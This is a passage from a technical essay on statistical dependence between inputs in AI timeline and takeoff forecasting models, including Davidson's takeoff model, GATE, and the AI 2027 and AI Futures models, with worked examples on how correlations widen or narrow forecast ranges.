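| Cotra | Compute needed, as a weighted mixture of hypotheses | Algorithmic progress varies with the hypothesis | None, because the other trends are fixed paths |
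| Davidson | Compute needed, size of the gap, returns to research and others | Investment, research, automation and output affect one another | Possible, but the code's instructions give no values |
| *GATE* | Those the user chooses to vary | Investment, compute, automation and growth affect one another | Left to the user's choice of values |
| Davidson and Houlden | Initial speed-up, returns to research, distance to physical limits | Better AI software speeds up research on AI software | Not given in later papers that cite the model |
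| Tadepalli | Six growth rates and other parameters | Growth in research effort affects both conditions for an explosion | None |
| Li and colleagues | Waiting times between ideas and, in one version, the strength of the feedback | Each idea makes later ones arrive sooner | None |

### A mixture of hypotheses

Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. One was based on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another on all the computation brains performed over evolution. The other four combined the size of a brain-like neural network with different assumptions about how much training it would need. Cotra gave the six hypotheses weights of between 5% and 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were wrong.

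Each hypothesis has its own distribution for the compute needed, and the forecast is a weighted average of these distributions. Cotra also set the pace and ceiling of algorithmic progress separately for different hypotheses. This creates some dependence without a correlation matrix, because choosing a hypothesis determines both the compute requirement and the algorithmic trend. But hardware prices and spending follow the same path under every hypothesis.

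The omitted dependence most likely to matter is between the compute requirement for advanced AI and spending growth. If the requirement is lower than expected, useful products will arrive sooner, and their revenue will pay for larger training runs. This correlation is therefore negative, and by the sign rule it widens the range of dates.

Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, one requiring 6 more orders of magnitude of effective compute and the other 12. If effective compute grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year under both, the waits are 8 and 16 years. If it grows by 1 order of magnitude a year under the easier hypothesis and 0.6 under the harder one, the waits are 6 and 20 years.

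Davidson used the same distribution for the requirement but let spending and research respond to AI progress. The median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 under biological anchors. Davidson attributes the difference to higher maximum spending, faster research through automation, and the possibility of running AI systems on very large amounts of compute once they exist. Replacing fixed trends with such a model can therefore shift the centre of a forecast as well as change its width.

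### How progress feeds on itself

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. This version of takeoff ends at roughly human level. In the model, the three factors that make up effective compute (software quality, computing power per dollar and spending) affect one another in a loop:

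1. Companies spend more on training runs and on research into software and hardware.
2. The research improves algorithms and chips, with diminishing returns.
3. Better algorithms, better chips and more spending increase effective compute.
4. With more effective compute, AI can automate more tasks.
5. Automated work speeds up research and raises economic output, which pays for more spending.

Davidson's best guess is that the 100% system needs 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the 20% system, although anything from 1 to 8 seems plausible. If effective compute grew by an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, takeoff would last eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully lengthens this to about twelve years, and adding automation shortens it to about five.

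Because of the loop, an unexpected rise in output affects hardware, software and training budgets in the same draw. A forecaster does not need to enter a correlation between their growth rates, and doing so would count the link twice.

The loop does not cover dependence among the constants in its equations. Two of these constants describe how quickly software and hardware research run into diminishing returns. Estimates of both rest on a view of how hard it is to find new ideas, so a forecaster who is too optimistic about one may be too optimistic about the other, which makes the correlation positive. Higher returns to either kind of research shorten takeoff, so drawing the two constants independently makes the range of takeoff lengths too narrow. If the two resulting growth rates are equally uncertain, a correlation of 0.5 between them raises the standard deviation of their sum by 22%.

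### Easier AI and faster takeoff

The Monte Carlo analysis also links the effective compute gap between the 20% and 100% systems to the total requirement. If the 100% system needs only 3 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap cannot be 5. Excluding such combinations lowers the median gap from 4 to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff from five years to about four. Including the possibility that research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy lowers the median takeoff further, to about three years.

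Unlike a copula, a limit of this kind changes the inputs' marginal distributions, so a forecaster who adds such a limit should check that those distributions still match the original judgment.

A low compute requirement also makes progress across the gap faster. If AI turns out to be easy to build, the largest training run will still be using only a small fraction of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so companies can increase that fraction quickly. A small gap therefore tends to come with fast growth, and this negative correlation widens the distribution of the gap divided by the growth rate.

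According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the published results come from 10,000 draws. The takeoff lengths in the table cover only draws in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2100, which has an 89% chance of happening in the full analysis.

| Percentile | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AI could automate 100% of tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
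| 10% | 2028 | 2030 | 0.8 years |
| 20% | 2030 | 2033 | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 2038 | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| 80% | 2059 | 2070 | 7.6 years |
| 90% | 2088 | After 2100 | 12.5 years |

Each column is sorted separately, so a row does not describe a single future. For example, the median dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years.

The table still shows that early dates tend to go with short takeoffs. If takeoff length were independent of starting date, the same starting dates and lengths would put the 10th percentile for full automation at roughly 2031 and the 80th at roughly 2065, compared with the published 2030 and 2070. The model's equations and the limit on the gap could produce this dependence on their own. A forecaster who took only the starting dates and takeoff lengths from the website and sampled them independently would lose the dependence.

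The correlation can also be negative. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explains that if the total requirement is fixed, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because the systems that come before takeoff do less to accelerate research. Across all draws, uncertainty about the requirement outweighs this effect and makes the correlation positive. Someone who is confident about the requirement should therefore not use the correlation from the full simulation.

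Davidson adjusted the simulated distribution by eye, mainly to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in training and deployment that the model omits. The final 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.3 and 20 years, and the median stayed at about three years.

### Whether the simulation used rank correlations

Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* can apply rank correlations to its inputs. According to its instructions, users enter three values for each input, which become the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of that input's distribution. They can then adjust the correlations in a spreadsheet tab called "rank_correlation_between_buckets", a name that suggests the correlations apply to groups of inputs.

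The instructions do not list the groups, the values Davidson used or the reasons for those values, so they do not establish that the published results included any non-zero correlation. A reader would need the completed spreadsheet from the published run to check.

If the tab does contain values, the reader should compare each one with the equations. A correlation between two constants, such as the returns to software and hardware research, adds a dependence that the loop leaves out. The requirement and the gap are already linked by a limit, so a correlation between them would add to that existing dependence. The program also produces nine scenarios from different timelines and takeoff assumptions. For these, it takes the requirement and the gap from a separate sheet, where a user can choose them as a pair.

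### How the dates have moved

Since 2023, effective compute has grown much faster than the model's projected 2.5-fold a year, at about 12-fold a year by one estimate. Three years at the faster pace would put it two orders of magnitude above the projection, a gap equal to about five years of growth at the projected rate. That change alone would move the median from 2043 to about 2038.

Recent evidence on automation also fits the early part of the distribution. The published run gave only about a 10% chance that AI could readily automate a fifth of software and hardware research tasks before late 2026. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI was measuring 3.1 workdays of AI agent activity for every human workday in its research organisation. This suggests that progress is well ahead of the model's median, although it does not measure the share of tasks that AI could automate.

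Whether an earlier date also means a shorter takeoff depends on why the date moved. If AI is easier to build than expected, takeoff should be shorter too. In an early draft of Davidson's report, lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to 40%. But if the date moved because companies increased their spending early, they may have less room left for the rapid growth that makes a short takeoff possible. The positive correlation in the simulation combines these cases, so a forecaster should update the input that changed and rerun the model.

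### Inputs that the user chooses

*GATE* treats investment as endogenous, calculating it from economic conditions instead of taking a fixed path. Users can try different parameter combinations in an interactive version. The equations cover the effect of faster automation on investment, but users are responsible for choosing parameter values that make sense together.

One pair to check is the compute needed for full automation and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily plentiful output on automated tasks can make up for scarce output on the others. Someone who thinks the last human tasks will be hard to automate may expect both a high compute requirement and a low elasticity. In that case the two inputs are negatively correlated. Since a high requirement and a low elasticity both slow growth, varying the inputs separately would understate the range of growth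 forecasts.

Dependence can also exist between models. Tadepalli takes the baseline elasticity of 0.61 and the top of its range, 0.83, from *GATE*. Other models of AI and growth use values from 0.5 to 0.67 and draw on aggregate estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. If those estimates are a poor guide to AI, several models will be wrong in the same direction. A forecaster who averages their results should not treat them as independent evidence.

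Epoch AI's earlier Direct Approach leaves a similar choice to the user. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that the approach estimates how much compute a language model would need to write scientific text that people cannot tell from a human's. Two of its uncertain inputs are the length of text that must pass as human and a "slowdown factor", which is how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell the difference. Longer text raises the compute requirement and a larger slowdown factor lowers it, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

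A user who thinks people are poor judges might demand a longer text to compensate. The two inputs would then be positively correlated, and drawing them separately would make the range of requirements too wide. The Direct Approach also projects algorithmic efficiency, spending and hardware costs separately. Unless the user links these projections, the model will omit the shared effect of a boom or slump in investment, and the range of dates will be too narrow.

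### Returns to software research

Models of a software explosion depend on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of progress boosts research by more than enough to keep up the pace, and slows down if r is below 1.

Tadepalli reports that Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and that the estimate is based on computer vision. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has already fully automated AI research. How far the explosion goes depends on r, the initial speed-up from automation, and how far software is from its physical limits. The equations include the feedback from better software to faster research, but they cannot show whether these three starting values are related.

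The most important pair is probably r and the distance to the limits. If many large improvements remain, research will tend to have higher returns now and more room to continue, so the correlation is positive. Suppose r is log-uniform over its range, which gives a 58% chance that it is above 1, and the limits have a 50% chance of being far away. The chance of both is 29% if they are independent and 37% if they have a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5. Drawing them independently would therefore understate the chance of a large explosion.

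Tadepalli's model has two conditions. AI must become efficient enough to supply more research labour from the same chips, and capable enough to take over the tasks that still need people. The model measures each condition as a return, and both returns must exceed 1:

Efficiency return = efficiency growth / growth in research effort.

Capability return = k × s × h / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort).

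Here h is the growth of AI's time horizon and s is the share of that growth due to software. The number k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Growth in research effort appears in both denominators, so the two returns rise and fall together even with independent draws.

This shared denominator has little effect. In the simulation, the efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. Both hold in 49% of draws, compared with about 48% if the conditions were independent. As long as each condition kept its own probability, any dependence between the two returns would leave this figure between 41% and 56%. Misjudging that dependence therefore would not change the conclusion that an explosion is plausible but uncertain.

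Correlation between the inputs to a single return can change that return's distribution. The pair most likely to matter is efficiency growth and growth in research effort. They are probably positively correlated, as noted earlier, so drawing them independently overstates the uncertainty in their ratio, the efficiency return. Ignoring this correlation affects the predicted speed of an explosion more than the predicted chance of one. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the return exceeds 1 would rise only from 56% to about 58%, because its median is already close to 1, but the chance that it exceeds 2 would fall from about 7% to about 4%.

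Tadepalli also acknowledges that the growth rates for research staff and efficiency cover different periods. The staff figure comes mostly from the period since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. If research effort grew faster in the later period, the estimated efficiency return is too high. Adding a correlation to the model cannot correct this, because the error is in the centre of the estimate. The forecaster would need both growth rates from the same years.

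Two inputs to the capability return, k and h, are also linked, because both use METR's set of tasks. If the recorded times exaggerate how much longer the long tasks take people, the time horizon will seem to grow too fast, which makes h too high. The same error makes long tasks seem to account for too much of the work, which makes k too low. These errors are negatively correlated and partly cancel when the model multiplies k by h, so drawing k and h independently overstates the uncertainty. The effect on Tadepalli's main result is small, because knowing k would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion and knowing h would remove almost none.

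### The timing of a software explosion

Li and colleagues treat progress as a series of separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea improves AI software, which makes the next idea arrive sooner on average. If r is above 1, the waiting times shrink fast enough for infinitely many ideas to arrive in a finite time. The equations break down at this "explosion time". Li and colleagues present their dates as illustrations rather than forecasts.

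In one example, r is 1.386, each idea doubles the quality of software, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average. The average explosion time is 19 months, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. The equations account for each idea shortening later waits, but once the average waits are set, the random variation in each wait is independent of the others. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not hold under arbitrary dependence.

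This version leaves out shared delays, which is probably its most important omission. A chip shortage or a problem with checking AI-generated results could lengthen several waits in a row, making them positively correlated. Because the explosion time is the sum of the waits, positive correlation widens its range. If every pair of waits had a correlation of 0.3, the average explosion time would stay at 19 months, but the standard deviation would rise from 7.0 to 11.9 months.

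The size of an idea might also depend on the wait before it, though Li and colleagues assume that the two are independent. If large ideas take longer to find, the long wait delays the explosion, but the large improvement speeds up everything after it. These effects partly cancel, so a positive correlation would narrow the range.

In another version, r itself is uncertain. Li and colleagues use a distribution based on a published 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. They also use a simpler model in which progress is smooth, so that the explosion time is

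T = 1 / (ε × g).

Here g is the current growth rate of software quality, and ε is the strength of the feedback. ε is zero when r is 1 and grows as r rises above 1. If an explosion is going to happen, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten.

These long waits occur when r is just above 1 and ε is close to zero. They are common enough to make the mean wait infinite, even though every wait is finite. An analyst should therefore report the median and the chance of passing particular dates instead of the mean.

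The calculation keeps g fixed while r varies, but the same evidence can affect both. Researchers estimate r by dividing growth in software efficiency by growth in research effort. If they have overestimated efficiency growth, both r and the current pace, g, are lower than they think. The two are therefore positively correlated, and since higher values of both bring the explosion nearer, ignoring the correlation makes the range too narrow.

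Dependence could make long waits much more likely in this model. If software were improving only half as fast in the cases where r is just above 1, the chance of waiting more than ten years would rise from 7.4% to 15%. The average wait would still be infinite unless g could grow without limit as r approached 1.

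## Checking the AI 2027 and AI Futures models

The forecasts published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 start from what AI systems can already do rather than how much compute advanced AI will need. One estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The other estimates how long takeoff will last from that point. The AI Futures Project, which produced both forecasts, has since replaced them with a single model and revised that model during 2026.

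### Adding up the gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods, and Lifland gives more weight to "benchmarks and gaps". This method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Seven gaps in ability then separate that system from a superhuman coder. Each milestone is strictly harder than the last, so AI has to cross the gaps in order, and the model adds up the times, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

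The model simulates the gap in time horizon from the horizon's doubling time. The other six gaps have lognormal distributions, shown below with the medians of two other forecasts, one by Jurkovic and one combining the views of two professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

| Gap, in months | Lifland's median | Lifland's 80% interval | Jurkovic's median | FutureSearch's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
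| Large codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 0.8 to 45 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1 to 48 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1 to 30 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the column | 24.5 | 4.3 to 151 | 16.6 | 61.9 |

Lifland and Jurkovic draw the gaps with a positive correlation because they expect that if one of these abilities is hard to achieve, the others probably will be too. They don't give the size of the correlation in their description of the method, so a reader would have to look it up in the simulation code. The range of possible effects is easy to calculate from Lifland's six intervals.

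### What the correlation does to the total

If the six gaps are perfectly dependent, every gap is at the same percentile in each draw, so the 10th percentile of the total is the sum of the six 10th percentiles. The same is true of the median and the 90th percentile. If the gaps are independent, the percentiles of the total have to be calculated numerically. The figures in the next table are approximate and leave out the time-horizon gap.

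| Correlation between the logarithms | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean | Standard deviation | Total of two years or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 44 months | 130 months | 68 months | 100 months | 20% |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 34 months | 150 months | 68 months | 127 months | 38% |
| Perfect dependence | 4 months | 24.5 months | 151 months | 68 months | 185 months | 49% |

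Moving from independence to perfect dependence brings the median forward by more than a year and a half and more than doubles the chance of crossing all six gaps within two years, but does not change the mean. The effect is the same as in the earlier example of two skewed stages, but larger because there are more gaps and most are more uncertain.

Moving from a correlation of 0.5 to perfect dependence barely changes the 90th percentile but makes the standard deviation much larger. The extra spread is in the most extreme totals, which fall outside an 80% interval.

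In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing as titotal (2025) added Lifland's six medians to get 24.5 months, but noted that the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians. This holds unless the gaps are perfectly dependent. If they are independent, 24.5 months is only a little above the 20th percentile of the total, so setting every input to its median would give a very optimistic summary of the simulation.

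The model next converts months at the 2024 pace into calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up its own development. The speed-up grows with the fraction of the total gap that AI has crossed, so it shortens long and short totals in the same proportion and preserves the relative effect of the correlation. Lifland and Jurkovic also assume that growth in compute and in the number of human researchers slows from about 2028 or 2029. Only the longer draws extend past that point, so the slowdown stretches the late tail further.

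### Evidence for correlated gaps

The forecasters' disagreements support a positive correlation. All six of FutureSearch's medians are above Lifland's, and none of Jurkovic's are. If the forecasters disagreed about each gap for unrelated reasons, FutureSearch would probably have some medians below Lifland's, and Jurkovic would have some above. The forecasters seem to differ mainly in how hard they expect the last steps to automation to be, which is a worldview in the sense used earlier. The evidence is limited because there are only three sets of answers and Jurkovic adopted Lifland's reasoning for the first gap.

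Scores on existing tests offer weaker support. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories. Models that are good at one kind of task are usually good at others. But much of this correlation could come from a common trend, since newer and larger models do better on almost everything.

Some gaps could be negatively correlated. Lifland reduced the estimate for working without feedback to between 10% and 50% of its original size, reasoning that an AI that can handle huge coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. If the codebase gap turns out to be long because AI has to learn this skill to cross it, less of the feedback gap would remain. A single positive correlation for all pairs misses such overlaps, though a general tendency for AI progress to be easier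 or harder than expected probably outweighs them.

### Links the timelines model left out

The correlation covers the sizes of the gaps but not some closer connections between inputs. Lifland estimated the codebase gap by assuming that two further doublings in task size would take three months each, then halving the result. But the simulation draws its doubling time separately, with an 80% interval from half a month to 18 months. The codebase gap should be several times longer when doublings take a year than when they take three months. titotal pointed out that the assumed three months was also inconsistent with later parts of the simulation, where doubling times can be much shorter. Calculating the gap from the drawn doubling time would fix both problems.

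Another missing link was between the starting time horizon and the shape of its growth. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40% to 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The starting horizon does not appear in this formula. titotal reports that a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median arrival date of 2035 from the simpler method, which extends the time-horizon trend directly. If AI were that far behind, we would have little reason to expect doublings to keep getting easier, so the model should not vary the two inputs separately.

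Lifland agreed that they are dependent. In a May 2025 update, Lifland made superexponential growth more likely to begin as time horizons lengthen, and warned that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also adjust the schedule of probabilities. This and other changes moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in the benchmarks-and-gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030.

### A takeoff forecast with a fixed starting date

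Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate in *Takeoff Forecast* that the median time from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task, is about one year. They assume throughout that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team completed the timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late, when moving the scenario's dates would have required a lot of rewriting.

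A takeoff forecast made for one arrival date gives the distribution of takeoff lengths for that date only, so it cannot show whether takeoff would be faster or slower if the superhuman coder arrived in 2032 instead. Someone who drew an arrival date from the timelines forecast and a takeoff length from the takeoff forecast would be assuming that the two are independent, which Kokotajlo and Lifland never claimed.

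One of their arguments implies dependence. They expect that most barriers to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also block a superhuman coder that year, so the coder's arrival would be evidence that the barriers are absent. Suppose the chance of a serious barrier is 50%, and the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027 is 20% without the barrier and 4% with it. If the coder arrives in 2027, the probability of the barrier falls to 17%. The short takeoff in the forecast partly reflects this evidence, so a forecaster who expects the coder to arrive later cannot simply reuse the takeoff estimate.

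The two forecasts also use different values for how much a superhuman coder would speed up progress in algorithms. In the timelines forecast, Lifland's median is 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40. In the takeoff forecast, the value is always 5. A larger speed-up would make the superhuman coder arrive earlier, because AI would already be helping on the way there, and would also shorten takeoff. Drawing the value once and using it in both forecasts would therefore have created a positive correlation between the arrival date and the length of takeoff. In their notes to the code, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, Jurkovic and Lifland acknowledge that they did not have time to include uncertainty about these speed-ups, or growth in training compute, in the takeoff simulation.

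### One model for arrival and takeoff

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, simulates both periods in the same run. It follows an AI company from the present through the automation of coding to superintelligence, so factors that speed up early progress can also affect later progress.

The model's takeoff depends heavily on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Software efficiency, S, grows at a rate proportional to research effort divided by S^β, where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Research effort is research taste multiplied by how fast the company can run experiments. Better software also improves AI's research taste, and m is the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles.

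Suppose that AI does all the research, and that only its taste and software improve. By the time taste has doubled, S has grown by a factor of 2^(1/m), and new improvements are 2^(β/m) times harder to find. Each doubling of taste therefore takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. If m is larger than β, then b is below 1 and progress accelerates.

The AI 2027 takeoff model had a b of about 0.7, while the median in the new model with Lifland's inputs is about 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months at 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. The full model is less extreme because growing compute and better coding also speed up research. But b is very uncertain, and it is 0.7 or lower in 17% of all runs.

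Among the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, that share is 35%. Runs with such strong feedback are therefore about 2.6 times as likely as the others to produce one that year. If between 3% and 15% of runs produce a superhuman coder that soon, a normal copula would need a correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 between early arrival and strong feedback to give the same result. This is a moderate link, and most early runs still have weaker feedback than AI 2027 assumed.

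### Equations and specified correlations

The model's developers give two reasons for the link. First, some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. A low β, for example, slows the decline in returns to research throughout a run. Second, they specified correlations between the inputs that control how fast AI improves at coding and those that control how fast its research taste improves. Faster improvement in coding makes the superhuman coder arrive earlier, and faster improvement in taste lowers b.

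They do not say how much each reason contributes. Rerunning the model with the specified correlations set to zero would show this. If the share of 2027 runs with strong feedback stayed close to 35%, the equations would account for nearly all of the link. If it fell to 17%, the specified correlations would account for nearly all of it.

In the model's sensitivity analysis, the date when AI automates coding depends most on the current doubling time of the time horizon, how strongly growth accelerates, and the time horizon that automated coding requires. The length of takeoff depends most on how fast research taste improves. Because the two sets of inputs barely overlap, the specified correlations may well account for much of the link between the date and the length of takeoff. If so, the link rests largely on the developers' judgment that coding and research taste go together, and a reader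 who disagrees should change the correlations before using the joint forecast.

### Whether early arrival means fast takeoff

Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, is unsure that its positive link is right. If AI takes longer to automate coding, far more compute will have accumulated by then, and he says the first methods to reach the threshold would probably use compute inefficiently. AI researchers would then have large, easy improvements to make and plenty of chips to run on, so a late takeoff might be extremely fast.

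The model already covers part of this argument because it projects compute growth, so runs in which takeoff starts later begin it with more compute. It doesn't cover the point about inefficient methods, but a modeller could add a correlation that makes software research more productive after automation in runs where automation required a lot of effective compute. That would work against the correlation between coding and taste. Davidson's model contains a similar tension, since a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival when the total compute requirement is fixed.

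The sign of the correlation matters most for the date of superintelligence, which is the arrival date plus the length of takeoff. Suppose the standard deviation is four years for the arrival date and three years for takeoff length. The standard deviation for the date of superintelligence is then 5.7 years if their correlation is 0.3, 5.0 years if it is zero, and 4.2 years if it is −0.3. A forecaster who shares Kokotajlo's doubt could use a positive correlation in some runs and a negative one in others, in proportion to how convincing each argument seems.

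### The 2026 updates

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

A later update changed how the model estimates the effective compute this milestone requires. The original model used only METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project now also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster runs the model with each of the three methods and combines the results in a mixture with their own weights. All of them give coding uplift the most weight.

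The three methods are not independent, although Kokotajlo took their very similar dates as some reason for more confidence. All three use the same equations and the same projections of compute and staff, and they differ mainly in how they set one level of capability. The same person chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland did look at the results of a simplified version before setting the uplift inputs.

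If the error in each method's date has a standard deviation of three years, the error in the average of the three dates has a standard deviation of 1.7 years when the errors are independent, but 2.7 years when every pair has a correlation of 0.7. Using a mixture avoids this apparent gain in precision, because each draw uses a single method and the range stays about as wide as a typical method's. Kokotajlo then made the final forecast slightly narrower than the mixture, and that adjustment does depend on how independent the methods are.

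The uplift method has a dependence of its own. In a simplified version, with uplift minus 1 growing exponentially, the time until an automated coder is

doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which together put the required uplift 21 months away. Evidence on the current uplift and the doubling time comes partly from the same surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If those estimates are right, the doubling time is about 2 months and an uplift of 20 is only 5 months away. But if the staff had become more prone to exaggerate, and the true uplift at the end was 2, the doubling time would be 3.5 months and the wait 15 months. Drawing the two inputs separately could combine an uplift of 4 with a doubling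 time of 3.5 months, or an uplift of 2 with a doubling time of 2 months, giving waits of 9 and 8 months. Separate draws would therefore understate how much the forecast depends on whether the surveys are right. Kokotajlo partly allows for this by choosing a lower uplift and a longer doubling time than the surveys suggest.

The project still runs the model separately for each forecaster, which keeps each person's inputs together, as recommended earlier for surveys about AI risk. Kokotajlo's median for how fast research taste improves is 3 on the model's scale, compared with Lifland's 2.3, and Kokotajlo also expects an automated coder sooner. Mixing one person's taste estimate with the other's coding estimate would weaken the link between faster taste improvement and an earlier automated coder.

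Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research suggested that a recent model, Opus 5, matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Given the link between coding and taste, Brendan, the team's third forecaster, took this as a sign that human-level coding was also nearer. Lifland raised the estimate for taste from 2.1 to 2.3 because of the same results.

Brendan also adjusted the arrival date while keeping its connection to takeoff. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan considered these figures overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80% by giving each run a new weight instead of drawing new arrival dates. The following table simplifies the calculation to three periods.

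| Automated coder arrives | Share of runs | Brendan's probability | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| From then until January 2035 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Later | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Each run keeps its own takeoff, so the new distribution preserves the relationship between arrival and takeoff. If, for example, takeoff lasted less than a year in 40%, 25% and 10% of the runs in the three periods, the overall chance of such a short takeoff would fall from 34% to 31%. Adjusting only the arrival date would have left it at 34%. Brendan did weaken the relationship in another step by setting random upper and lower limits on the length of takeoff without regard to the arrival date.

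The update also made takeoff somewhat slower. In earlier versions, a company benefited from better algorithms immediately, but now it has to train a model with them first. This change makes a very fast takeoff less likely, no matter how early the automated coder arrives.

All the forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This leaves out a shared cause of delay, because a government slowdown could lengthen both the time until the automated coder and the takeoff after it. A reader who wants to predict when these events will actually happen has to add the possibility of a slowdown, and should apply it to both periods in the same run.

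## Testing whether dependence changes the conclusion

Most published AI timeline models leave out some dependence between their inputs, but an omission matters only if correcting it would change what someone does with the forecast. Anyone who can run the model can check this by changing only the dependence.

### The comparison test

1. Choose the quantities the decision rests on, such as the chance of arrival by a certain date, the 90th percentile, or the chance that two things both happen. Note the value at which the decision would change.
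2. Save the input values from a run of the model, with one column for each input. Shuffle each column separately and rerun the model. This is the independent run, and every marginal distribution is exactly what it was before.
3. Reorder the columns to match a correlation matrix that has a reason for each entry, and run the model again.
4. Do the same for strong dependence, once in the direction that widens the forecast and once in the direction that narrows it. Skip any sign that nobody could defend.
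5. Compare the quantities from step 1 across the runs.

Equations inside the model, such as a link from revenue to investment, stay the same in every run. The number of draws also needs to be large enough to distinguish a real difference between runs from sampling noise. With 5,000 draws per run, a gap of two percentage points between two estimates near 20% has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

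Suppose a government will start an emergency programme if the chance of arrival within five years is above 10%. The table below shows the test for the earlier example, which has three inputs and a median wait of eight years. The reasoned run uses the correlations from that example: 0.5 between hardware and algorithmic growth, −0.3 between the gap and algorithmic growth, and 0.3 between the gap and hardware growth. The widening run uses a correlation of −0.7 between the gap and each kind of growth, and 0.7 between the two kinds. The narrowing run uses 0.7 between the gap and each kind of growth, but keeps the correlation between the two kinds at 0.5 because investment drives both.

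| Run | Median | 90th percentile | Within 5 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 years | 15.4 years | 18% | 3.7% |
| Reasoned matrix | 8 years | 16.6 years | 20% | 5.4% |
| Strong, widening | 8 years | 21.3 years | 27% | 12% |
| Strong, narrowing | 8 years | 11.0 years | 3% | 0.01% |

As before, dependence leaves the median unchanged. Three runs support the programme and one does not. The forecaster can then work out how strong the narrowing would have to be to change the conclusion. With the correlation between the two kinds of growth still at 0.5, the chance of arrival within five years falls to 10% when the gap's correlation with each of them reaches about 0.5. Judging whether a correlation could plausibly be above 0.5 is easier than estimating it exactly.

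Ferson and colleagues describe dispersive Monte Carlo sampling, a quick way to produce a very wide spread of results. Each pass draws one percentile, u, and uses it for every input that raises the result and 1 − u for every input that lowers it. In their example with four inputs, this increased the mean from 3.1 to 4.9 and the standard deviation from 2.4 to 7.7. The 90th percentile, about 6 with independent inputs, more than doubled. Because perfect dependence is often implausible, they also suggest using the largest correlations an analyst could defend. This method cannot find the narrowest spread. If three inputs all raise the result, two can offset each other, but nothing is left to offset the third.

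### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

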